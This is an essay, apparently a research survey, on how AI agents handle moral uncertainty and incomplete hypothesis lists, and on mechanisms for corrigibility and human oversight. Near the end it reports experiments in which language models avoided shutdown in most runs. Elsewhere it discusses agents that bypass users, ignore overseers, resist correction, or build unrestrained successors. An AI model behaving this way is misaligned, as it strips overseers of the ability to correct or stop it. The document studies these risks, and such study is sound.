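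The concentration result and its drawbacks carry over when the data are people's moral judgements. Credences move towards the theory that best predicts those judgements. If people share a bias, the best predictor may be a theory that includes the bias, and collecting more judgements will only increase credence in that theory. A judgement that no listed theory can explain may have no effect, just as Carey's faulty robot learned nothing from the human's orders.

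Ordinary observations might also count as moral evidence. *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?* (2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Ted objects to interracial marriage, then observes something surprising about Jan. Given his other beliefs, for instance about Jan's character, the observation counts against his moral view. One could object that the evidence against his view comes entirely from these background beliefs, but McGrath replies that observations also need background beliefs to support atomic theory. Her reply seems right, but a machine would need those background beliefs in its prior, and they can be as wrong as a model of human behavior.

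Other philosophers give reasons to doubt that a usable likelihood exists. The 80 per cent figure above was invented, and Tarsney says there is no way to check how reliable anyone's moral judgements are. Checking would require already knowing which judgements are correct. Where researchers can check people's judgements, they find overconfidence. For example, when people estimate a date or quantity by giving a range they are 90 per cent sure contains it, the correct answer falls outside the range far more than 10 per cent of the time.

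Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* raises a more basic difficulty. If fundamental moral truths are a priori, meaning that people can know them by reasoning alone, then any body of evidence entails them, and a perfectly rational agent would be certain of them before observing anything. Hedden finds this view plausible but doesn't argue for it. If it is correct, moral uncertainty comes from limited reasoning, and a machine would reduce it by working through arguments. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't cover that kind of learning because it assumes an agent who has already drawn every logical conclusion.

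How people form moral views doesn't settle which results carry over. *Empirical evidence for moral Bayesianism* (2024) reports experiments in which degrees of moral judgement behaved more like degrees of belief than like degrees of desire. The blog post *Choose*, however, argues that cultural change doesn't look like Bayesian learning. A Bayesian's beliefs should drift roughly like a random walk and shouldn't depend on the order of the evidence, but people absorb one culture as children and learn about others later. Even if people did update like Bayesians, their judgements could still be poor evidence of what is right.

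### Credences that never move

If there is no likelihood, the machine keeps whatever credences its designers gave it. It never becomes falsely certain of one theory, but it still acts on a fixed average, as the reservoir agent did once it had nothing left to learn. Hänni and Popper (2023) use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that, for a single decision, any rational procedure is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness. For repeated decisions, they defend Bayesian updating on "moral observations", so a machine that makes no such observations has no reason to change the weights.

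Fixed credences have an advantage for theories on the list. The paper-sorting robot stopped protecting legal documents because it saw so many flyers. In the food example, the machine avoids the factory farms as long as its credence in the theory about animals is above 2.9 per cent. If that credence starts at 5 per cent, evidence that favours the other theories by only 1.8 to 1 is enough to push it below the threshold. A machine with fixed credences takes in no moral evidence, so it can't lose the protection this way.

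### Deferring to people about what is right

In the off-switch example with payoffs of +10 and −50, waiting was worth 9 and acting was worth 4, because the human stopped the plan exactly when it was bad. Suppose instead that the two payoffs come from rival moral theories, and that the overseers would approve the plan 80 per cent of the time whichever theory is correct, because it is profitable. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 from acting, so the machine goes ahead.

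Deference therefore carries over only if the machine believes that people track the moral truth. The corresponding belief in reward learning is easy to justify. Tea is the right answer because Maria wants it, so she can go wrong only through slips, bad information or a poor grasp of her own preferences. If moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, everyone can be wrong at once. Tarsney's evidence of past moral error would then give a machine grounds for ignoring its overseers, except on questions of fact where they know more than it does.

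Some philosophers find the pursuit of mind-independent moral facts objectionable in itself. *(Im)moral theorizing?* (2023) examines an argument by Matthew Bedke and Max Hayward against non-naturalists, who believe in moral facts outside the natural world. Non-naturalists must be willing to become less confident that torturing babies is bad if they get evidence that the moral facts are otherwise, and Bedke and Hayward consider this willingness immoral. The paper offers a response on the non-naturalists' behalf. The worry is practical for a machine, because its designers would want to stop it if it reached such a conclusion, and it could dismiss their horror as human error.

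An anti-realist, who denies that there are mind-independent moral facts, needs another meaning for "true objective". It could mean whatever people would endorse if they were well informed and had thought carefully. *Choose* suggests another option, which is to limit moral claims to a particular culture. On either reading, a theory is missing from the prior if the people concerned would endorse it but the designers didn't list it. Human judgements are then relevant evidence, and the case for deference is much closer to the one in reward learning. The two cases still differ because people may be bad at predicting what they would endorse after more thought.

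Expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes, also have to explain what it means to have credence in a moral theory. Hedden cites work by Andrew Sepielli arguing that expressivists face the problem of moral uncertainty too, and *Moral Uncertainty* has a chapter on the subject. Someone who thinks there is no correct answer even after reflection would have to say nothing is missing from the prior, though people could still hate what the machine does.

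### Testing the list

A test like the burn-in period that Milli and colleagues gave their robot also needs predictions. Designers could collect firm moral judgements and count those that at least one listed theory supports. The food planner would fail if the sample included the judgement that factory farms are the worst plan, since no weighting of its theories ranks them last.

A failure of this kind occurs either because the list is too short or because the people who made the judgement were mistaken. Bobu and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when their robot arm's model couldn't explain a push, but the researchers could ask participants what they had meant. In the moral case, people can confirm that they find factory farming wrong, but that doesn't establish that it is. The test also can't reveal a consideration that everyone in the sample overlooks.

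### When the credences come from people

Nearly all the results from reward learning carry over if the machine learns its credences from human judgements. In the procedure Szabo and Modgil describe, researchers ask people what should happen in simulated dilemmas, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer each person's reward function, and combine the results. The inference step can fail in all the ways described earlier, including through a missing feature or a mistaken model of the human.

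Whether the result about concentration carries over depends on how the machine interprets people's answers. Suppose 55 out of 100 people favour a deontological verdict and 45 a utilitarian one. If credences are shares of opinion, as in Szabo and Modgil's paper, deontology gets 55 per cent, and surveying 1,000 people with the same split would leave it at 55. But a machine could instead assume that one theory is correct and that each person independently identifies it 60 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the 100 answers would make it 98 per cent confident of deontology, and 1,000 would make it practically certain. Using shares avoids this false confidence, but because shares measure agreement, a theory that nobody in the sample favours gets zero credence.

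Simulated dilemmas also leave out context. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, a self-driving car in a tunnel can kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger, and people surveyed say it should swerve. The real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and would risk seriously injuring one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that swerving hard is now more than duty requires, so the machine should put less credence in the utilitarian verdict. The survey couldn't have shown this because nobody had thought of the third option.

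| Result from reward learning | Moral facts independent of people | Credences learned from human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence can raise an unlisted hypothesis** | Carries over | Carries over |
| **Belief concentrates on the best predictor** | Only if moral theories predict something | Only if the judgements count as evidence for a single correct theory |
| **Without new evidence, the agent acts on a fixed average** | Carries over, given a common scale | Carries over once the survey ends, given a common scale |
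| **Uncertainty gives a reason to defer** | Only if people track the moral truth | Carries over while people can still teach the machine something |
| **Poor fit reveals a missing hypothesis** | Only if moral theories predict something | Carries over, but people's errors look the same |
| **Omissions can do harm** | Carries over | Carries over |

### Putting theories on one scale

Moral hedging has difficulties that barely arise in reward learning, such as the lack of a shared unit between moral theories. The office-supplies robot could average its reward functions because its designers had written them all in the same units, for one person who trades paperclips against staples.

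Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has 40 per cent credence in an impartial theory, on which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and her family 10. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. The charity's expected score is 424 and her family's is 40, so the money goes to the charity. But the impartial theory determines only the ranking of options and the ratios between differences, so dividing all its scores by 100 represents it equally well. The expected scores are then 28 for the charity and about 36 for her family, so the money goes to her family.

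Hedden shows how hard it is to choose a sensible scale. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Totalism ranks worlds by total happiness, and averagism by average happiness. An agent who uses these quantities directly as scores should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident in averagism. Multiplying the averagist scores by 12 billion would balance the two theories in this case, but totalism would still dominate for larger increases in population and averagism for smaller ones. Neither theory determines where the balance should lie.

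He examines three proposals for fixing the scale:

- Ted Lockhart gives every theory the same range of scores in every decision. Hedden objects that this forbids a decision from mattering more under one theory than another, even when it concerns creating ten billion people who are each very slightly less happy than average.
- Sepielli once suggested, and later disavowed, matching scores where theories agree. Totalism and averagism agree about worlds with one person, where happiness levels of 10, 4 and 2 can score 10, 4 and 2. They also agree about the relative differences when two people have those levels, but totalism now gives 20, 8 and 4. The scores can match in one set of worlds or the other, but not both.
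- Jacob Ross defines the scale by what a morally uncertain person ought to choose. Hedden calls this circular if the scale is supposed to tell her what to choose.

A machine serving several people faces the related problem of comparing their preferences. Hedden thinks this may be easier than comparing moral theories, which have no shared biology, because two people who have the same painful operation and react in the same way probably suffer about equally.

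### Theories that don't fit the formula

Some moral theories may have no suitable scores. Makins mentions the Ten Commandments, which prohibit and require things without measuring how bad each violation is. Hedden considers theories on which giving to charity is good but optional. Under such a theory, someone choosing between keeping $1,000 and donating it may do either, whether the donation would be made online or by post. If keeping the money scored the same as each kind of donation, the two donations would have to score the same, even though donating online is better because the money arrives sooner.

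Absolute prohibitions are also a problem. No finite scores can represent a theory that forbids any risk of murder, however small, even for a very good chance of saving a life. Giving murder a score of minus infinity would make the theory override all others if it had any credence above zero.

Theories with finite scores can also outweigh all the others. With Makins's original numbers, the impartial theory determines where the lottery winner's money goes even if her credence in it is only a little over 2 per cent. Makins notes that this is the same sensitivity to stakes that made hedging attractive. An unlikely hypothesis with a huge loss can also determine what a reward-uncertain robot does, but the robot can check whether the loss is real by watching people, while a moral hedger without a likelihood has no comparable check.

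*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests that few credible moral theories only rank options, since a plausible theory should be able to treat bombing a school as much worse than donating $4,999 instead of $5,000. It proposes representing an imprecise theory by a set of scoring functions. If a theory really does only rank options, most of the resulting decision rules would be very permissive. They would exclude an option only if another option is better under some theories and at least as good under all the rest.

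### Should anyone hedge at all?

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, offers a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. He blames the assumption that value can be meaningfully compared between moral theories. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choice-worthiness is undefined under very minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also argues that every theory of choice under moral uncertainty produces pathological results, so his conclusion doesn't favour any rival rule.

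In defense of hedging, Tarsney replies that the content of theories can settle how to compare them. If two theories value pleasure in the same way and only one of them also values beauty, pleasure gives them a common unit. This works well for closely related theories, which is enough to show that hedging sometimes makes sense, but it helps less in comparing utilitarianism with the Ten Commandments. For theories that lack the structure needed for such comparisons, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest other tools, some borrowed from voting theory.

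MacAskill has compared choiceworthiness to electric charge. People can measure charge in different units, but the choice of unit doesn't affect which object has more. If choiceworthiness is similar, comparisons of it between moral theories have correct answers, though a designer would still need a way to find them.

Jennifer Carr's 2020 proposal, which *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* favours, does without theories. The agent spreads its credence over how good an option might really be:

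E[u(a)] = Σ cr(u(a) = λ) · λ, with the sum over all the values λ that option a might have

Here cr is the agent's credence, and u is the true measure of moral choiceworthiness, whatever that is. A machine built this way could give some credence to the possibility that an option is terrible without having a theory of why. Its designers would still have to supply those credences, and any terrible value of u they left out would again have probability zero.

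Makins proposes that the agent ask how much it would desire an option if a given theory were true. The answers are all degrees of the same agent's desire, so they share a scale, and the agent need not let one theory's enormous numbers dominate. This is a natural suggestion for a person, but a machine's designers would have to specify its desires, so they would again have to choose a scale for reward functions.

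Hedden also doubts that anyone needs a rule for hedging. He thinks a good person cares about things like honesty or her children, and that there is something fetishistic about caring instead about minimising one's expected wrongness. Tarsney replies to objections of this kind that rational action depends on the agent's beliefs about the value of its options, including its uncertainty about them. Whichever of them is right about people, the charge of fetishism has little bearing on a machine, because nobody needs a machine to have admirable motives and it still has to choose when its designers disagree.

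### Could hedging replace outside correction?

A machine that takes many moral views into account may seem to have less need of people who can stop it. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Kyle Bogosian defended moral uncertainty in machines by arguing that moral disagreement hampers cooperation between engineers, policymakers and philosophers, and that any single theory is unlikely to be right. A hedging machine can also be cautious in every decision, including those too fast or numerous for a person to review.

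Human oversight has weaknesses too. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that the European AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary skills, training and authority, but that people disagree about what this means. Overseers can be hurried or self-interested, and may stop a good plan.

But hedging works only on the theories the machine has, so it gave the food planner no reason to hesitate about the factory farms. It also can't guard against a bad choice of scale or a sign error in one of the theories, because the machine hedges with the faulty numbers. Someone outside the machine can object without relying on its list of theories, just as the people on the reservoir's shore could tell without a theory that their houses were flooding.

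The most serious reply is that the overseers may lack the missing theory too. A slave-owning society would probably have approved of a machine that ignored the interests of slaves. Tarsney expects that we also make moral errors that nobody alive today could guess, and if so, present-day overseers will miss them.

This reply shows that correction is fallible, but correction can be worth having even if it usually fails. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the list leaves out something important. The machine's preferred plan is worth 3 more than the alternative if nothing is missing, and 100 less if something is. Overseers who wrongly stop one good plan in five lose 0.95 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.57 on average. If they notice an omitted harm with probability h, they prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 100 × h = 5h, so they are worth having if h is above about 11 per cent. If they miss every harm the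 machine misses, h is zero and overseeing it only reduces expected value.

Overseers are probably most likely to notice harm when it falls on people who can complain. Farm animals and future generations can't shut the system down, so human correction protects them only if somebody else speaks up. A small credence in the right moral theory may help them more than a human overseer would, provided that someone included that theory in the prior.

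A fixed list of moral theories also doesn't change when human opinion does. Overseers who approve of a practice today may condemn it in thirty years, and they can then add the missing theory if the machine lets them. A machine that judges this change by its current list would have the same reason to resist it as the reservoir agent had when its designers wanted to add the houses.

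## Ways to act when the list of hypotheses may be incomplete

Designers can rarely be sure that their list of hypotheses is complete. They can make the list much longer, or reserve some probability for hypotheses they have missed. They can also have the agent assume the worst and ask a person for help when it is unsure, or make it accept correction regardless of the value it assigns to its own plan. Each approach protects against some omissions but relies on something else that the designers could get wrong.

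### A much longer list

Earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house from blocks in a simplified version of Minecraft, with help from an assistant that can't see her plan. They both gain a point for each correct action and lose one for each wrong action.

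No computer can store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The assistant uses a neural network, trained on example houses, to predict the human's next actions and the rewards, and it searches ahead through possible moves using those predictions. On houses outside the training set, a simulated builder working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions. The builder and assistant together completed 80 per cent, and the builder needed only 158 actions. The assistant also helped real people and could learn from a correction. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

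But every one of those goals is an arrangement of blocks in which each correct block earns one point, whoever places it. If a player wants to build the roof herself, none of the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals gives the assistant a reason to leave it to her. The reservoir agent had the same problem with only three candidates. A longer list also doesn't supply an accurate model of the human, which Laidlaw and colleagues consider essential.

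A far broader prior, introduced by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, covers every computer program. Each program is a hypothesis about how the agent's observations arise, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "she wants lemon water" takes 20 more bits to write than "she wants tea", it starts about a million times less probable. Twenty observations that each favour it by two to one would make the two equally probable.

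Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because updating it requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's observations so far. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can identify all of them. The agent can improve its estimate by running more programs for longer, but it never learns how large the remaining error is.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. They call this assumption "innocuous" because the class of hypotheses is so large. But the class is still incomplete, because an agent that uses the full prior is not computable, and so a world containing a second such agent is not in the class. Any version that runs on a real computer also has to leave out most programs.

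For value learning, the bigger gap is that these programs predict what the agent will observe, including its reward signal, but not what is good. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, warn that the reward an agent learns to maximise may differ from what its designers intended. An agent could find the correct program for the world and still have no hypothesis about that difference.

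A prior over programs would give more credence to moral theories that can be written more briefly. Suppose the theory that counts farm animals takes four bits more than each of the food planner's other three theories. Its credence is then about 2 per cent, below the 2.9 per cent needed to stop the factory farms. Four bits is half a character of ordinary text, and a different programming language could easily reverse the difference. In reward learning, evidence can eventually correct an arbitrary starting point like this one, but a moral hedger without a likelihood keeps it permanently because it can't update on evidence.

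### Probability for something else

Designers who can't name what is missing can still reserve some probability for it. Suppose Maria's robot starts with 45 per cent on coffee, 45 per cent on tea and 10 per cent on a catch-all, "something else". She fills the kettle. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability that a person who wants something else would fill the kettle, which depends on what that person wants. If that probability is 0, the catch-all drops to zero, and if it is 1, the catch-all rises to about 16 per cent.

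The catch-all also doesn't specify a plan's value, which the robot needs to calculate an expected value. Suppose the off-switch robot assigns probability 0.9 to its plan being worth +10 and 0.1 to the catch-all. The plan's expected value is then 9 + 0.1v, where v is its unknown value if the catch-all is true. Setting v to −50 gives the robot the beliefs that made it wait for a human, and setting v to +6 gives it the beliefs that made it act.

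In moral hedging, v would be the choiceworthiness of a plan under a theory that nobody has formulated. If the designers gave every plan the same v, the ranking would not change, and the food planner would still choose the factory farms. To change the choice, they would have to mark that plan as riskier than the others, which requires some idea of what might be wrong with it.

A rough hypothesis covering unlisted errors may be enough. Suppose the designers of the reservoir agent assign a probability of 1 per cent to "something we haven't listed is wrong". They stipulate that in this case the operators would try to switch the agent off 90 per cent of the time, anything the agent did by itself would be worth −10, and human control would be worth 0.7. The calculation is then the same as when the true function V was on the list, and one attempt to switch the agent off stops it from filling the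 reservoir.

The agent with V on its list could lower the water and carry on. The agent with the catch-all doesn't know that the houses are the problem, so the best option it can evaluate is to hand over control. A catch-all can therefore preserve a reason to defer that a correct hypothesis would remove. But the designers made up all the numbers. If they had assumed that the operators would reach for the switch as rarely under the catch-all as under the other hypotheses, the agent would have learned nothing from the attempt.

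### When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis

Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to add a new hypothesis to the list. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) proposes an extension called open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the probability and likelihood of the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, remain symbols without numbers. In another, the agent states its probabilities only on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the agent adds it to the list and then checks how well it would have predicted the evidence already collected.

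Suppose Maria's robot has watched her take a lemon on ten mornings, and a tea drinker would take one on one morning in four. If the designers then add lemon water to the list, and someone making it always takes a lemon, those ten mornings favour it over tea by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The robot can make this update only if it has kept a record of what she did, because its old posterior covers only coffee and tea.

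In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adjusting the probabilities of older hypotheses when an agent adds a new one. The probabilities of the events that the agent already knew about keep the same ratios to each other. For example, if tea was at 75 per cent and coffee at 25, and the new hypothesis gets 20 per cent, tea goes to 60 and coffee to 20. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get.

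Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. An affair seems far more likely than an ordinary friendship. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility explains the evidence that made an affair look likely, so friendship should become more likely relative to an affair. Similarly, when designers tell the reservoir agent about the houses, it should reconsider what it inferred about crops and fish from the operators' earlier attempts to stop it.

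The missing likelihood is again the difficulty with a new moral theory. If moral judgements count as evidence, a machine can check how well the theory fits past judgements. If they don't, the designers have to choose a credence for the theory.

All three accounts describe how beliefs should change once the new hypothesis is available. They don't give a machine any reason to let people add that hypothesis, and the reservoir agent had a reason to stop them.

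### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know and has a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed share β, for example 95 per cent.
2. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
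3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. It hands over to the mentor if that estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, for any class of events up to a given complexity, designers can choose the models and set β high enough that the agent almost certainly never causes such an event for the first time. The designers don't have to know in advance which events are dangerous.

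The performance results assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's hypotheses. Pessimism alone can't replace a missing hypothesis. Suppose a food planner applies the same worst-case rule to moral theories, and the theory about animals has a credence of 2 per cent. With β at 95 per cent, the other three theories have enough combined credence for the planner to drop the theory about animals, so it chooses the factory farms. With β at 99 per cent, it keeps that theory, under which the farms score −100, and rejects them. But if the theory isn't on the list, the farms have a worst case of 8 and the next best plan 5, so even the most pessimistic planner chooses the farms.

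Ebtekar and Cohen make the pessimism part of the prior. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with a probability that falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

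Suppose an event has just occurred for the first time, and the agent gives probability p to its starting an endless run of −L rewards. Everything the agent could do is then worth at most

1 − (L + 1) · p

With L at 2 million, this is −1 or less once p reaches about one in a million. The prior over programs guarantees that p is never too small, because for every event with a short description it also contains a short program in which that event leads to disaster. Ignoring a constant that depends on the choice of computer, p is at least about one in a million for an event with a 20-bit description. Each additional bit doubles the L that the designers need.

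Ebtekar and Cohen also assume that the true environment is in the prior, and their performance bounds depend on its weight. The proof of their safety result doesn't use that weight, but it does require the prior to include a disaster hypothesis for every simple event. If the true environment were missing, the safety result would still hold, so the agent would not be the first to cause such an event. But nothing would limit how often it called a mentor, which would make it less useful.

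Even if the prior includes the true environment, the agent could need a very large number of safety handovers. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, L is 2 million and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound on the expected number of handovers is about 140 billion steps, though the real number may be far lower. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't achieve a new result unless a mentor achieves it first. Neither the agent nor its prior is computable. A practical version with fewer programs would protect only against events for which it still had a disaster hypothesis.

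The event must also show up in the agent's own record of actions, observations and rewards. For example, the agent can't avoid a shore flood that no sensor reports.

This kind of caution doesn't need a list of moral theories. If no mentor has ever built a factory farm, the agent won't build one either, even if it has no theory under which animals matter. But the caution only protects against actions without precedent. It wouldn't stop the agent from building a factory farm where people already run them, or from taking part in slavery in a slave-owning society.

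### Obedience before the task

Everything so far tries to improve the agent's estimate of what its plan is worth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference independent of that estimate. Its agent has five objectives in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval;
2. keep the off switch reachable;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

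Waiting scores +1 on the top objective, while acting without approval and switching itself off both score −1. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. If the task is worth between −10 and +10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 can be enough. The off-switch robot that considered only task values of +10 and +6 had no reason to wait for a human who might err. With these weights it waits anyway, because acting would lose it 86 points on the top objective, more than it could gain on the others.

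The agent always waits for the human when it can, however unreliable the human is, so it would wait even for the toddler in the self-driving car. When the human knows less than the agent, the agent loses less by waiting if it is honest. In the example about deleting files, the assistant got its best average payoff, 1.75, by sometimes bypassing its user. If it always waits but truthfully tells her which system the code is for, she can approve only the code that fits, and the average payoff rises to 2.

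Always waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result. The paper proves that an agent can accept correction and still do harm on average, or do good on average without accepting correction. The proof that the paper's own agent benefits people assumes that the overseer stops every plan that, given what she knows, looks worse than shutdown. A food planner built this way would present the factory-farm plan, wait, and go ahead if the overseers approved.

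The guarantee for longer interactions would cover few useful agents. As printed, its conditions can all hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that each step counts for less than a ninth of the one before. This is because the smallest safety margin, which can't exceed the fourth weight, has to be larger than everything the agent could gain or lose in later steps.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for ranking an agent's objectives strictly instead of weighting them. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each task is worth up to 10. With eleven tasks left, it can gain more by ignoring the instruction. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks required. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because all the plans that earned it would have the same infinite value and the agent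 couldn't choose between them. Under this lexicographic ranking, the agent compares plans by obedience first and considers tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction.

The paper recommends building this ranking in, as Carey did with his hard-coded shutdown response, and learning only the task from data. If the data record people's choices but not whether they wanted the machine to shut down at the time, the machine learns whichever preference was more common. It will then either always try to stay on or always try to switch itself off.

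A strict ranking works better for a shutdown instruction than for most moral rules. If "do not kill" ranks first, a robot can't drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

### Leaving some options unranked

The same paper argues that people's preferences are often incomplete: they neither prefer one option to another nor consider the two equally good. Someone comparing a cheap flat with a quiet one may weigh price against noise differently each time. If an interface forces her to pick, her answers will vary, and a machine will mistake her for error-prone even if she is perfectly rational. A machine that is certain of her utility then never defers to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" removes the apparent errors. If she is rational, deferring to her is then never worse than acting without her input, judged by each of her criteria.

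That is weaker than a reason to defer, because acting may be equally defensible. It also doesn't make up for a missing criterion. A food planner that treats its three theories as separate, incomparable criteria still ranks the factory farms above plan D, because all three theories rank them that way. It would find the two plans incomparable only if it also had a theory about animals.

Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It may prefer a good ten-minute run to a bad one, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one, so it gains nothing by postponing its shutdown. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose among the available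 lengths nearly at random and to collect almost as many coins as possible within each.

Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer longer runs. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long game and gets two coins, while Thornley's agent chooses each game half the time and gets 1.5 on average. It would still choose the long game only half the time if that game offered 100 coins. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and doubts that they are worth accepting before anyone has shown that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Cullen and colleagues also recognise the loss.

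How reasonable the tax is depends partly on how likely it is that the true objective is missing from the list. A reservoir agent with these preferences would still fill the reservoir, because none of its candidate objectives gives weight to the houses. But it would not give up anything to keep running, so the operators could stop it when they saw the water rise. If V were on its list, its indifference to being stopped would help them much less.

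### Errors in the rules

| | What has to be right | What it costs | If a moral theory is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longer list** | The kinds of hypothesis on it and the human model | Computation and slower learning | Helps only if an added theory covers the gap |
| **Catch-all** | Invented numbers for people's reactions and for each plan | Chances lost to false alarms | Helps only with plans that designers mark as risky |
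| **Pessimism with a mentor** | Disaster hypotheses and safe mentors | Harmless novelty | Can prevent new wrongs but not familiar ones |
| **Ranked obedience** | The top objectives and the overseers | Human time and attention | The overseers have to notice |
| **No preference about length** | The training | Gains from longer runs | People have to stop the machine in time |

A sign error would be most serious in the ranked objectives. If the top-ranked objective rewarded acting and penalised waiting, the agent would never wait, and nothing it learned about the task could outweigh that. But designers could find this error by pressing the button once. An objective that is right in every test but wrong elsewhere would be harder to detect, for instance if the agent recognises a typed order to stop but not a spoken one. The paper's bound on the probability of failure depends on the largest error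 in any possible situation, which no finite set of tests can establish.

Experiments with language models show that a priority stated in words can fail. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so confusion may have caused much of it. None of these models had ranked objectives of the kind described above, so the experiments don't test whether such objectives would work better.

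A mentor's mistakes can weaken the protection that depends on precedent. If L is only just large enough to stop Ebtekar and Cohen's agent from being the first to cause some event, one mistake by a mentor ends the guarantee for that event. L must be about five times as large to also stop the agent from causing the second occurrence, and about 120 times as large for the tenth. Mentors must also stay safe in situations that other policies have created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop it.

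An agent can also follow a correct rule at the wrong time. For example, switching off an aeroplane's autopilot is safe only if a qualified pilot is ready to take the controls.
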